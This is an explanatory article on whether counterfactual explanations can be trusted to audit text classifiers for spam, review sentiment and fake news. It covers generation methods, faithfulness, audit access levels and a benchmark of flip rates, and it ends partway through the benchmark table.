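# Can counterfactual explanations be trusted to audit text classifiers for spam, review sentiment and fake news?

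## What it means to audit a text classifier with counterfactual explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a short fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many are black boxes, meaning that people can see their outputs but either can't see or can't understand how they work. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly edited version of a text that the classifier labels differently from the original. People use it to try to learn something about why the classifier chose the original label.

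*Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2024) includes a spam example that begins "Sunshine Quiz Wkly Q! Win a top Sony DVD player", asks which country the Algarve is in and gives a number for replies. A filter that marks this phone message as spam is clearly right, but an auditor still wants to know why it did so. The cause may have been the prize, the reply number or the abbreviations ("wkly", "ansr"). If it was the abbreviations, the filter might also mark harmless messages from people who write to friends that way. One method in the study gets a different label by rewriting the opening so that the winner will "bring home" a "videodisc musician", while leaving the reply number and the abbreviations unchanged. It is hard to tell whether that edit explains why the filter marked the original message.

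Counterfactual explanations are tested on three standard tasks: spam detection, sentiment analysis, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, and fake-news detection, which sorts articles, or often just headlines, into real and fabricated. A reader can usually tell from the wording whether a review is positive, but whether a headline is true depends on events outside the text.

The classifiers also differ. The simplest counts the words in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results. Anyone who has the weights can read them. A random forest feeds the same counts to many decision trees that vote (Delaunay and colleagues used 500), and a small neural network passes them through a few layers of arithmetic. BERT is a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the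 task. The BERT classifier studied in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) has 110 million parameters. A large language model can classify a text from a prompt, a plain instruction given with the text, without any training on the task.

### The nearest text with another label

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its usual form. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the money at £45,000. The explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the answer is different, and it leaves the inside of the system alone. For text, McAleese and Keane write the search as

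$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $x$ is the original text, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the other label and $d$ a measure of distance. Of all the texts that the classifier would label $y'$, the counterfactual is the one nearest to $x$. In practice a method finds some nearby text and has no guarantee that it is the nearest.

People want a counterfactual to be valid, minimal and plausible. Delaunay and colleagues ran several methods on a one-line review, "This is one of Polanski's best films", against a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller BERT. One method changed "best" to "worst", and the label changed. That counterfactual is valid, meaning that the classifier gives the edited text a different label. A method's flip rate is the share of texts for which it finds a valid counterfactual. Another method blanked out "Polanski's best films". The result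 is also valid, but it scores worse on minimality, which is how little the counterfactual differs from the original by a stated measure of distance. A third method returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all", which fails on both minimality and plausibility, which is how far the result reads like a text someone would write. A counterfactual can also be minimal but implausible. In another of the study's examples, "ill" replaces "best", and a count of changed words makes "ill films" exactly as minimal as "worst films".

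A counterfactual explanation can depend heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student's prediction to come out average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under plain squared distance, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. When they rescaled each variable by its spread, the answer became an exam score of 33.1 and a grade average of 3.5. For the same model and student, the main change had moved from the grade average to the exam score. The same problem arises with texts, because one can count changed characters or changed words, or measure the distance between numerical encodings of the two texts, and the nearest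 text may differ depending on the measure.

There is a technical reason to care whether a counterfactual is plausible. Finding one is close to the same optimisation problem as finding an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example a counterfactual "by a different name". With images, the altered picture seems to fall slightly outside the space of real images, and they conclude that it matters at least as much for the new input to come from a *possible* world as for it to be close to the old one. McAleese and Keane separate the two by purpose, since attackers want changes that nobody notices, while explainers want changes that a reader can notice and understand. A filter's verdict on a "videodisc musician" does show how the filter behaves, but on a kind of message that no sender is likely to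 write.

### Feature attribution, and faithful against plausible

The main alternative is feature attribution, which explains a label by scoring each word's contribution to the output. In the Polanski review, "best" might get a high score and "of" a score near zero. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. LIME deletes words at random, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages how much a word adds to the output across many combinations of the other words.

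A local approximation like LIME's depends on how wide a range around the original input it covers. Wachter and colleagues illustrated this with a wavy score curve over a single variable, fitting straight lines around the same point over narrower and wider ranges. Some lines rose where others fell. Using one of them to bring the score down to −10 gave a value of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. A counterfactual search would return 2.15, which does reach the target. Wachter and colleagues add that the methods are generally incomparable, since a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants the local slope. Conversely, an auditor of a spam filter can't tell from a high LIME score for "Win" whether the message would get through without that word.

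For either sort of explanation, an auditor should care most about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to decide. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which for explanations in general means how convincing they look to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also hold that people can't judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

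In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more plausible-looking content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would have anything to do with how the classifier works. So good results with users don't show that an explanation is faithful.

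A test on the model can count as evidence that an explanation is faithful. An auditor can erase the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether the output stays the same (sufficiency). Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some of these tests, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and that seems the right question for an audit too.

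### Three claims that one edit can seem to support

A valid counterfactual proves that a specific edit changes the classifier's prediction, but readers can be mistaken when they infer more than that. Someone might make three claims based on the Polanski edit, and these need quite different amounts of evidence.

**The claim about the edit** is that replacing "best" with "worst" changes the classifier's label for this review from positive to negative. Running the classifier on the edited review shows whether the claim is true, at least if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text.

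**The claim about the decision** is that the review got its positive label because of the word "best". The edit doesn't establish this, because it both removes "best" and adds "worst". The classifier might also label "This is one of Polanski's films" positive, in which case adding "worst" caused the change. To find out, an auditor could delete "best" or replace it with a neutral word like "early". Unless the method that blanked out three words missed a shorter answer, blanking "best" alone didn't change the label, so "Polanski's" or "films" had some part in the decision.

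A counterfactual that leaves a word unchanged doesn't show that the classifier ignored the word. Wachter and colleagues warn of this for attributes in general, and their law-school network illustrates it. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed the student's race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. An auditor who looked only at white students would have found no sign that the network used race.

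**The claim about the model** is that the classifier relies on words like "best" across reviews in general. One review can't establish that, however carefully someone has tested it. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a model's sensitivity to a feature as the probability that the model gives different labels to the two inputs in a randomly drawn pair, where the inputs are identical except in that feature. If the feature is the choice between "best" and "worst", the Polanski edit proves that the sensitivity is above zero, but the labels could differ in one pair in a hundred thousand or in nearly all of them. Estimating the sensitivity takes many pairs and a defensible way of drawing them, since results from short enthusiastic reviews alone may not hold for other reviews.

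### What an auditor wants to know

An audit assesses a system methodically, usually against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The provider is the party that runs the classifier.

An auditor of a text classifier mostly asks about errors, shortcuts and unequal treatment. Errors are the easiest to check, because the auditor can measure the error rate on labelled texts without explanations. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task. Yadav and colleagues mention pen marks on X-rays in a model meant to detect lung cancer; a fake-news classifier might similarly rely on a publisher's house style. A classifier with a shortcut can have a low error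 rate on test data from the same source, so auditors turn to explanations for evidence about the model itself. Unequal treatment might mean a spam filter that blocks more honest messages from people writing in a second language, or a sentiment classifier that gives reviews lower scores for naming a particular country.

How useful a counterfactual is in an audit depends on how the rule is written. Cen and Alur express a requirement as a function $g$ and say that a classifier $f$ complies when $g(f) \le 0$. One of their examples is individual fairness, under which similar inputs must get similar outputs. A counterfactual is a pair of similar inputs with different outputs, so a single one may prove a breach if the measure of similarity suits the task. Two reviews that differ only in saying "best" or "worst", for example, should get different labels. Another of their examples, statistical parity,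 limits the gap between the rates at which a classifier selects members of two groups. Individual counterfactuals don't measure these rates, however many are collected. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals don't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess an algorithm for racial bias.

An experiment on court documents suggests that better explanations don't get around this. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned a legal version of BERT on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty didn't shrink the disparities between demographic groups, but it made the SHAP explanations worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. An auditor would have been wrong to infer a change in fairness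 from the change in the explanations. The experiment covers only one model and one corpus, but it is a good reason to measure unequal treatment directly.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can establish also depends on how much access the provider gives. The lowest useful level is **outputs only**, where the auditor submits texts and gets labels back. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, and argue that every auditor should have at least this much access because the results concern the system in use. Training data alone isn't enough, since the same data can produce many different models. With outputs only, an auditor can make counterfactuals independently by editing texts and resubmitting them. Some providers might also give the probability behind each label, which helps a good deal because the auditor can see when an edit moves the output towards the decision boundary, before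 the label changes.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical of audits that rely on outputs alone. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur accept that outputs don't reveal every problem, so the two groups disagree mainly about how often an auditor will need more than outputs.

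At the next level the auditor gets **outputs with explanations**. Yadav and colleagues study an arrangement in which the auditor sends a query and the model's provider returns a label and an explanation, using a method both sides agreed on beforehand. Wachter and colleagues proposed similar "auditing APIs", through which individuals or third-party auditors could request counterfactuals. The provider could lie, though Yadav and colleagues assume for their main results that it is truthful. An auditor who receives a counterfactual can submit the edited text to confirm that the label changes, but this doesn't reveal whether the provider had a closer and more embarrassing counterfactual available. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers a more restricted arrangement without mutual trust, in which the auditor sees labels and explanations only for a random sample of inputs. The auditor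 can't submit the edited text there, and so has to trust the provider's claim that the edit changes the label unless that text happens to be in the sample.

The highest level is access to **the model itself**, including its weights, internal activations and gradients, and the freedom to retrain it. Casper and colleagues class documentation, source code and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, and a provider could grant either kind without the other. For a linear model over word counts, access to the weights is nearly enough to check the claim about the model, since the auditor can look up the weight on "best". A fine-tuned BERT has 110 million weights and no single one corresponds to "best", so the auditor still has to run experiments, though access to the model's internals allows better ones.

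## How counterfactual texts are generated

A program searching for a counterfactual can try only a tiny fraction of the possible edits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a twenty-word message has about 200,000 variants that differ from it in one word and about 19 billion that differ in two. Each method must choose which variants to submit to the classifier, and that choice affects the explanation. If a method never tries replacing "best" with "early", an auditor can't learn from its results how the classifier treats "early".

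Delaunay and colleagues sort the methods by where the editing takes place. A transparent method edits the words directly. In their notation a text $x$ is a table of zeros and ones, where $x_{ij} = 1$ means that word $i$ of the vocabulary stands at position $j$. An edit adds a table $\epsilon$ whose entries are −1 (remove the word), 0 (do nothing) or 1 (add the word), and clips the result so that it still contains only zeros and ones:

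$$z_{ij} = \max(0, \min(1, x_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}))$$

An opaque method turns the text into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, changes the numbers and decodes the result back into words:

$$z = g^{-1}(g(x) + \epsilon)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder and $g^{-1}$ the decoder. A transparent method's $\epsilon$ can be read as a list of edits, but in a latent representation $\epsilon$ is a change such as adding 0.3 to the fortieth number, which people can't interpret.

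Delaunay and colleagues treat this as a spectrum with four grades. Their published outputs for one short film review show how much the methods differ.

| Method | Grade | What the generator draws on | Edit of "This is one of Polanski's best films" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | fully transparent | only the text itself | This is one of ___ ___ ___ |
| Growing Net | fully transparent | a thesaurus | This is one of Polanski's ill films |
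| Growing Language | partially transparent | word embeddings | This is one of Polanski's worst films |
| Polyjuice | partially opaque | a fine-tuned language model | This is one of Polanski's worst movies |
| CounterfactualGAN | fully opaque | a language model and a generator trained on the dataset | this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all |
| xSPELLS | fully opaque | an autoencoder trained on similar texts | no result |

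### Removing words

David Martens and Foster Provost introduced SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification) in 2014. It looks for a small set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every possible set is impractical, as Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) show in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. Their model predicts a person's gender from the films that person has watched, and it has the same form as a model over word counts. For a user with 34 films, the smallest counterfactual removed six, and an exhaustive search took almost two hours because there are 1,344,904 sets of six alone. For a user with 151 films, their program ran out of memory after checking the sets of four.

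SEDC is more selective. It removes each word on its own and records how far the classifier's score moves towards the other label. If no single removal changes the label, it takes the word whose removal moved the score most and tries removing it together with each of the remaining words. It keeps expanding whichever set of removed words has moved the score most, until the label changes. For the user with 34 films, a search that never backtracked would need only 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 runs of the classifier.

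For a linear model, this procedure always finds the smallest set, because each word's contribution to the score stays the same whatever the other words are. With other models it may find a larger set, even one that includes words it didn't need to remove. In the Polanski review, SEDC tried each word alone before arriving at three blanks, but it doesn't try every pair, so blanking only "best films" might have been enough. An auditor can check by putting the blanked words back one at a time.

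SEDC is attractive because it adds no words, so whatever the edit shows comes from the text and the classifier. But it leaves gaps where it removes words. A word-count model treats a missing word as a count of zero, which is an ordinary input. DistilBERT processes the sentence as a whole, and a sentence that ends in three blanks is unlike the reviews it was trained on. Removing words also can't reveal that a classifier responded to something missing from the text, such as when a spam filter marks a message partly because it contains no greeting.

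Ramon and colleagues also built two hybrids, LIME-C and SHAP-C, which rank the words by their LIME or SHAP scores and delete them from the top until the label changes. This addresses one weakness of feature attribution by testing whether a message is still classified as spam without a high-scoring word such as "Win". Both hybrids use 5,000 randomly altered copies of the text per explanation, so two runs on the same text can give different answers. SEDC gives the same answer every time, which is useful when other people may want to check an auditor's findings.

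### Replacing words with their neighbours

Growing Net, one of two methods that Delaunay and colleagues developed, takes replacements from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges meanings in a hierarchy from general to specific. For each word in the text, it collects the neighbours one step away (synonyms, antonyms, and more general or more specific terms) that have the same part of speech. It makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each with a random neighbour. If every copy keeps the original label, it makes 2,000 new copies with two replacements each, then three, and so on. When a round produces counterfactuals, Growing Net returns the one with the highest Wu-Palmer similarity to the original, a measure based on how near two words are to their closest common ancestor in WordNet.

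Growing Net searches thoroughly only in its first round. If each of twenty words has ten neighbours, there are 200 possible one-word edits, and 2,000 random copies will include practically all of them. There are 19,000 possible two-word edits, and 2,000 copies cover about a tenth of them at most. In the spam message that offers a Sony DVD player, Growing Net changed six words, so the first five rounds must have failed, but a counterfactual with two or three changes could still exist.

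The phrase "videodisc musician" in that edit also comes from the thesaurus. One sense of "player" is a musician, and Growing Net looks up a word by its spelling and part of speech without working out which sense the sentence uses. The "ill" in "ill films" probably has a similar origin, as the opposite of "well", whose superlative is "best". An auditor can therefore learn about the classifier from the change of label, but not from the odd wording, which comes from WordNet.

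Growing Language runs the same rounds but takes its words from an embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. "Best" and "worst" appear in similar contexts, so an embedding tends to place them close together despite their opposite meanings. This suits sentiment analysis well. At first the method accepts only very similar words. If it finds no counterfactual, it lowers the required similarity by 0.02 and tries again, down to a floor of 0.4. It returns the counterfactual with the fewest changed words among those it has found.

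The method may not find the fewest replacements possible. At each level of similarity, it tries one replacement, then two, then three, up to nearly the whole text, before it lowers the similarity requirement. It can therefore return ten close replacements when a single looser one would have been enough. Its version of the Sony message begins "Europe John Wkly Q ! Rest a technical Dr Laptop player" and changes about ten words in all. An auditor who took that for the smallest possible edit could badly overestimate how much of the message has to change to get past the filter. For the headline "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall", the method changed just one word, from "Political" to "Hilarious".

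### Searching over several kinds of edit

Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, allow replacements, insertions and deletions and treat the task rather like finding a route on a map. The original text is the starting point, and any text with the other label is a destination. The search always continues from the text $t$ with the lowest value of

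$$(1-w)\,d(x,t) + w\,h(t), \qquad h(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{\tau - \sigma(t)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original $x$, $\sigma(t)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the other label, and $\tau$ is the probability required, normally 0.5. For a spam message that the filter thinks has a 10% chance of being legitimate, $h$ is 0.8. An edit that raises the chance to 40% brings $h$ down to 0.2.

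The search begins with $w = 1$, which ignores distance and aims only to reach the other label. It then repeats with $w$ halved each time, giving distance more weight, and keeps the nearest counterfactual found so far until time runs out. The user can choose any measure of distance without retraining anything. Before the search starts, the program looks up the nearest training text that already has the other label, and it returns that text if the search finds nothing better. It therefore almost always returns a valid counterfactual, though sometimes a distant one.

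Gilo and Markovitch fine-tune a copy of DistilBERT on the texts of each class and use it to fill blanks with words that suit the target class. They also compile banks of words that are significantly over-represented in each class, with ten words for each relevant part of speech. For sentiment, they add WordNet antonyms. The program discards a candidate as implausible if the prediction loss of a fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, is more than 1.5 times higher on the candidate than on the original. One resulting edit replaces "dull" with "entertaining" in "this beautifully animated epic is never dull".

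The training corpus therefore strongly influences the explanation. The generator keeps proposing the target class's most typical words, so these appear in counterfactuals more often than other words that might have worked equally well. If a hundred counterfactuals for spam messages all contain the same few chatty words, the word banks may be the reason, and an auditor shouldn't treat the pattern as evidence about the model. The method also requires labelled texts from the right domain and the classifier's probabilities, and a provider may supply neither.

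### Writing with control codes

Polyjuice uses a language model to generate the whole counterfactual sentence. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of sentences and counterfactuals, each labelled with a control code that names the type of change. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The user supplies a sentence and either chooses a code or lets the model choose one. Delaunay and colleagues call this method partially opaque because the editing happens inside the language model, while the code indicates what type of change to expect.

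A user can also blank out the part of the sentence that Polyjuice should rewrite. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Polyjuice produces sixteen candidates for each text. For eight of them it selects where to edit, and for the other eight the researchers blank out every word that refers to a sensitive attribute. The blanks make Polyjuice more useful for checking for unequal treatment, because the auditor chooses which attribute the edit should target.

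Polyjuice generates sentences without using the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these sentences become explanations only when someone runs them through the classifier and keeps those that change its output. As a result, an edit may include changes that have nothing to do with the label. In "Polanski's worst movies", presumably "worst" changed the label, and GPT-2 produced "movies" only because it fit naturally in the sentence. To test the two words separately, an auditor would also submit "worst films" and "best movies".

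Polyjuice also depends on the pairs it learned from. *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that many classification problems have no such training data. Text-message spam seems to be one of them, since Polyjuice cut the Sony message down to "shine quiz wkly q! win wkly". The result is a valid counterfactual, but an auditor can't easily tell which of the many deletions mattered.

### Altering a numerical encoding

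xSPELLS uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses a text into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds a text from them. The method adds random noise to the encoding of the original, decodes the result and checks the label, until the label changes. The idea is that a decoder trained on real reviews should return something like a real review.

In practice, the counterfactuals can be very different from the original text. For "i love this story", which a random forest had scored 0.8, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) gives counterfactuals that include "i would recommend this book, but it s not like hepburn" and "just terrible music and". For a review that recommends something "for beginning french students", *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier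 Explanation* (2024) gives "worst shark move next book ever!" and another that begins with "chicken". xSPELLS also reports the most frequent words in its counterfactuals as part of the explanation, and "chicken" is in the top three for this review. An auditor can't reasonably conclude that the review was labelled positive because it lacks that word. The words "hepburn", "shark" and "chicken" don't appear in either original, so they must have come from what the autoencoder learned in training.

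Delaunay and colleagues explain that a small change to a text's encoding needn't produce a small change in its words. The decoder, written $g^{-1}$, is also only an approximate inverse of the encoder, so it may return a different text even when no noise has been added. An auditor can check for this by decoding the unchanged encoding and submitting the result to the classifier. If the label has already changed, the noise didn't cause it.

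CounterfactualGAN fits the formula less well, since it replaces random noise with a trained network. Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, compute a counterfactual as

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{Dec}(G(\mathrm{Enc}(x), y'))$$

The encoder Enc is BERT. The generator $G$ takes the encoding and the target label $y'$ and returns a new encoding, which the decoder Dec turns into words. In the first phase of training, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce texts from the dataset, while a discriminator network learns to predict the black box's labels from the encodings. In the second, $G$ learns to produce encodings that the discriminator classifies as real texts with the target label. $G$ must also be able to map its result back to the original, which discourages needless changes. Once trained, the system produces several candidates in a single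 pass and returns the one whose label from the black box is closest to the target.

The generator $G$ learns from a discriminator that imitates the classifier. Where the discriminator and classifier disagree, the discriminator will steer $G$ towards the wrong texts. The classifier itself is used only at the end, to choose among the candidates already generated. The Polanski output keeps only the opening of the review and replaces all the text that might have been informative about the classifier.

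Robeer and colleagues had good reasons for wanting realistic texts. Their example is the sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", labelled positive. Deleting words gives "I how the solve case", which nobody would write. A realistic counterfactual might replace "loved" with "hated", or "police" with "men". If the second edit changed the label, it would be much more interesting to an auditor, because the edit leaves the sentiment unchanged.

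### Using the classifier's gradients

With access to the model itself, a program can calculate which replacements are promising before it tries them. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this for single characters, as a way of attacking classifiers, and *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the version for words. Let $L$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the original label. The effect of replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ is approximately

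$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all words and positions, which the program uses to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. These estimates are linear approximations around the current text, and replacing a word is a large change, so they may be inaccurate and the program still has to run the classifier on the edited text. When one replacement isn't enough, the program uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits at each step and extends those. McAleese and Keane point out that HotFlip does not account for plausibility.

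Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, tried to keep the advantages of gradients and still get sensible text. Their method, CLOSS, first ignores words altogether and adjusts the numbers that represent them inside the classifier. It looks for new representations $E'$ that minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|$$

The first term is small when the model $M$ gives the target label $y'$, and the second penalises movement away from the original representations $e_j$, so that most positions stay nearly the same. CLOSS runs this optimisation for 30 steps. After each step, a language-model layer on top of the classifier's encoder converts the representations back into likely words, which produces 30 candidate replacements per position.

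The next stage estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others. CLOSS applies random sets of replacements to the text, then compares the average change in the classifier's score when a candidate is included with the average when it isn't. This approximates the candidate's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that SHAP also uses. Each run of the classifier tests many candidates at once, so about 300 runs are enough for a text of any length. Finally, a beam search combines the best candidates and stops as soon as the label changes.

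Unlike the other generators, CLOSS takes its proposals largely from the classifier being explained, which reduces the influence of an outside thesaurus or writing style. But it can only substitute words, so, like SEDC, it cannot detect when a missing word affects the classification. Limited access to the classifier is a larger obstacle. HotFlip and CLOSS cannot be used when a provider offers at most labels and probabilities, while Growing Net needs only labels.

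### Prompting a language model

The simplest recent approach is to ask a large language model for an edit. In FIZLE, the method from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) give the language model the text and the classifier's label. In the naive version, they ask for a counterfactual in a single prompt. In the guided version, they first ask the model which words caused the label, then ask it to change as few of those words as possible. They tried this with several GPT and Llama models and a DistilBERT classifier, without any extra training.

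Neither prompt lets the language model query the classifier. The model instead predicts which words a classifier for that task would probably use, based on how people write and talk about such texts. For the Polanski review, a sensible list would begin with "best", and the resulting edit would probably work on any good sentiment classifier. But an auditor may be looking for a shortcut, such as a fake-news classifier's reliance on a publisher's house style, and a language model that saw one article and its label would have no way of knowing about it. The guided prompt also states that the classifier "correctly predicted" the label, which is false when an auditor is investigating a mistake.

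With both FIZLE and SEDC, running the classifier on the edited text still shows whether the counterfactual is valid, but this check misses any candidates that were never proposed. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes the usual procedure as changing keywords and testing each change, and contrasts it with self-generated counterfactuals, in which a language model edits the text to explain its own label.

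Other methods use feature attribution to decide where to edit. TIGTEC selects words by their importance, and the more recent *FitCF* (2025) also uses feature importance to guide generation. Accurate attribution scores narrow the search sensibly, but if the scores are too low for a word that the classifier depends on, the generator is unlikely to change that word, and the auditor sees a valid edit to something else.

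### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

HotFlip's developers built it for attacks, but researchers now also use it to generate explanations, so an adversarial example can't be distinguished from a counterfactual by the algorithm alone. Pope and Fern distinguish them by how people would label the edited text. Both must change the classifier's label, but an adversarial example must also keep its original label in the judgment of human readers. Attack programs enforce this extra condition with rules, such as a minimum similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts. When Pope and Fern removed these rules from BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT, its failure rate on movie reviews against one classifier fell from 69.4% to 16.6%.

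Readers must be able to notice the change in a counterfactual explanation, but Robeer and colleagues point out that a noticeable change isn't necessarily relevant. A change from "him" to "her" is as easy to see as one from "good" to "bad", though only the second should affect sentiment.

The human label deserves more attention in audits than it usually gets. If replacing "best" with "worst" changes the classifier's label, the classifier is working as it should, and the auditor learns little about its faults. But if an edit changes the classifier's label while the correct human label stays the same, the classifier is wrong about one of the two texts. Pope and Fern define this as an adversarial example. It is probably the more useful finding, although a program that searches for such cases may find ones too rare to reveal much about how the classifier handles ordinary messages.

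Checking whether a classifier has labeled a counterfactual correctly is harder for fake news, because the wording alone doesn't determine the right label. Polyjuice changed the headline about Obama and Moneygall to "Obama is expected To apply for political asylum in Guantanamo Bay", and the classifier's label changed. Neither headline is true, so the classifier must have mislabeled one of them, but an auditor needs to know something about Obama to recognize the error.

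### Edits that leave the label unchanged

All these methods look for words that matter to the label. An auditor who suspects unequal treatment often wants evidence that something doesn't matter, and a counterfactual that happens to leave a word unchanged doesn't provide it. Alterfactuals are meant to provide that evidence by changing a text as much as possible in respects that should be irrelevant, while keeping the classifier's output nearly the same. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues explain the idea with a loan in *NOMATTERXAI* (2025). In a counterfactual, the applicant would have been refused with an income $1,000 lower. In a semifactual, the applicant would still have got the loan with an income of $80,000 instead of $100,000. In an alterfactual, the applicant would get the loan on their current income whatever their race.

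Nguyen and colleagues developed the first method for generating alterfactuals for text classifiers. For an original $x$ they look for the text $x^*$ that maximises $d(x, x^*)$ subject to keeping the same label and

$$|f(x) - f(x^*)| \le \delta$$

where $f$ is now the classifier's probability for that label and $\delta$ is 0.05. The program removes each word in turn to see how much the probability drops, then starts with the words that made the least difference. It replaces each with an opposite from the same semantic field, such as "Democrats" for "Republicans". The opposites come either from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, or from ChatGPT. In "The children listened to jazz all day", ConceptNet offers "adults" for "children" and "rock" for "jazz". The program keeps a replacement if the label, the probability and the general meaning of the sentence stay within their limits,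 and it rejects edits that create a double negative.

If an auditor changes "she" to "he" and the classifier gives the same label with almost the same probability, the auditor has direct evidence that the swap made almost no difference in that text. The classifier may still treat the two words differently in other texts.

The way the program selects its edits further limits the evidence. It starts with the words least likely to matter and keeps only the replacements that leave the classifier's label unchanged, so its successes alone will make almost any classifier appear unaffected by some attribute. An auditor should choose the attribute beforehand, make the same swap in every suitable text and also count the swaps that change the label.

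The tolerance of 0.05 can also hide a small but consistent bias. Suppose changing a country's name always lowers a review's probability of being positive by 0.04. Every such edit would pass as an alterfactual as long as the label stayed the same, but reviews close to the boundary would lose their positive label. Because the program compares each new version with the original text, replacements can also offset one another. If the first raises the probability by 0.05, the second can lower it by 0.10 and still pass. An auditor who can see the probabilities can avoid both problems by testing one replacement at a time and recording the probabilities.

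## Benchmark comparisons on spam, review sentiment and fake news

Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët compared counterfactual generators on spam, review sentiment and fake news by running them on the same texts and classifiers and scoring the results. They wanted to know whether opaque methods, which work through a numerical encoding, do better than methods that edit words directly. They first published the comparison in French, as *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire*, and an English version followed in 2024.

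Delaunay and colleagues tested SEDC, Growing Net, Growing Language, Polyjuice, xSPELLS and CounterfactualGAN on three classifiers: a small neural network, a random forest and DistilBERT. The texts were phone messages, short film reviews and news headlines, with average lengths between 12 and 21 words. For each of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset, they used 100 texts that the classifier hadn't seen in training. They measured flip rate, minimality, plausibility and run time.

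### How often each method finds a counterfactual

The table gives the flip rates. Each cell lists the result for the neural network, then the random forest, then DistilBERT.

| Method | Film reviews | Headlines | Phone messages (spam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Growing Net | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.29 / 0.84 |
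| Growing Language | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.61 / 0.17 |
| Polyjuice | 0.33 / 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| xSPELLS | 0.91 / 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.98 / 0.95 / 0.91 |
| CounterfactualGAN | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.05 / 0.03 |

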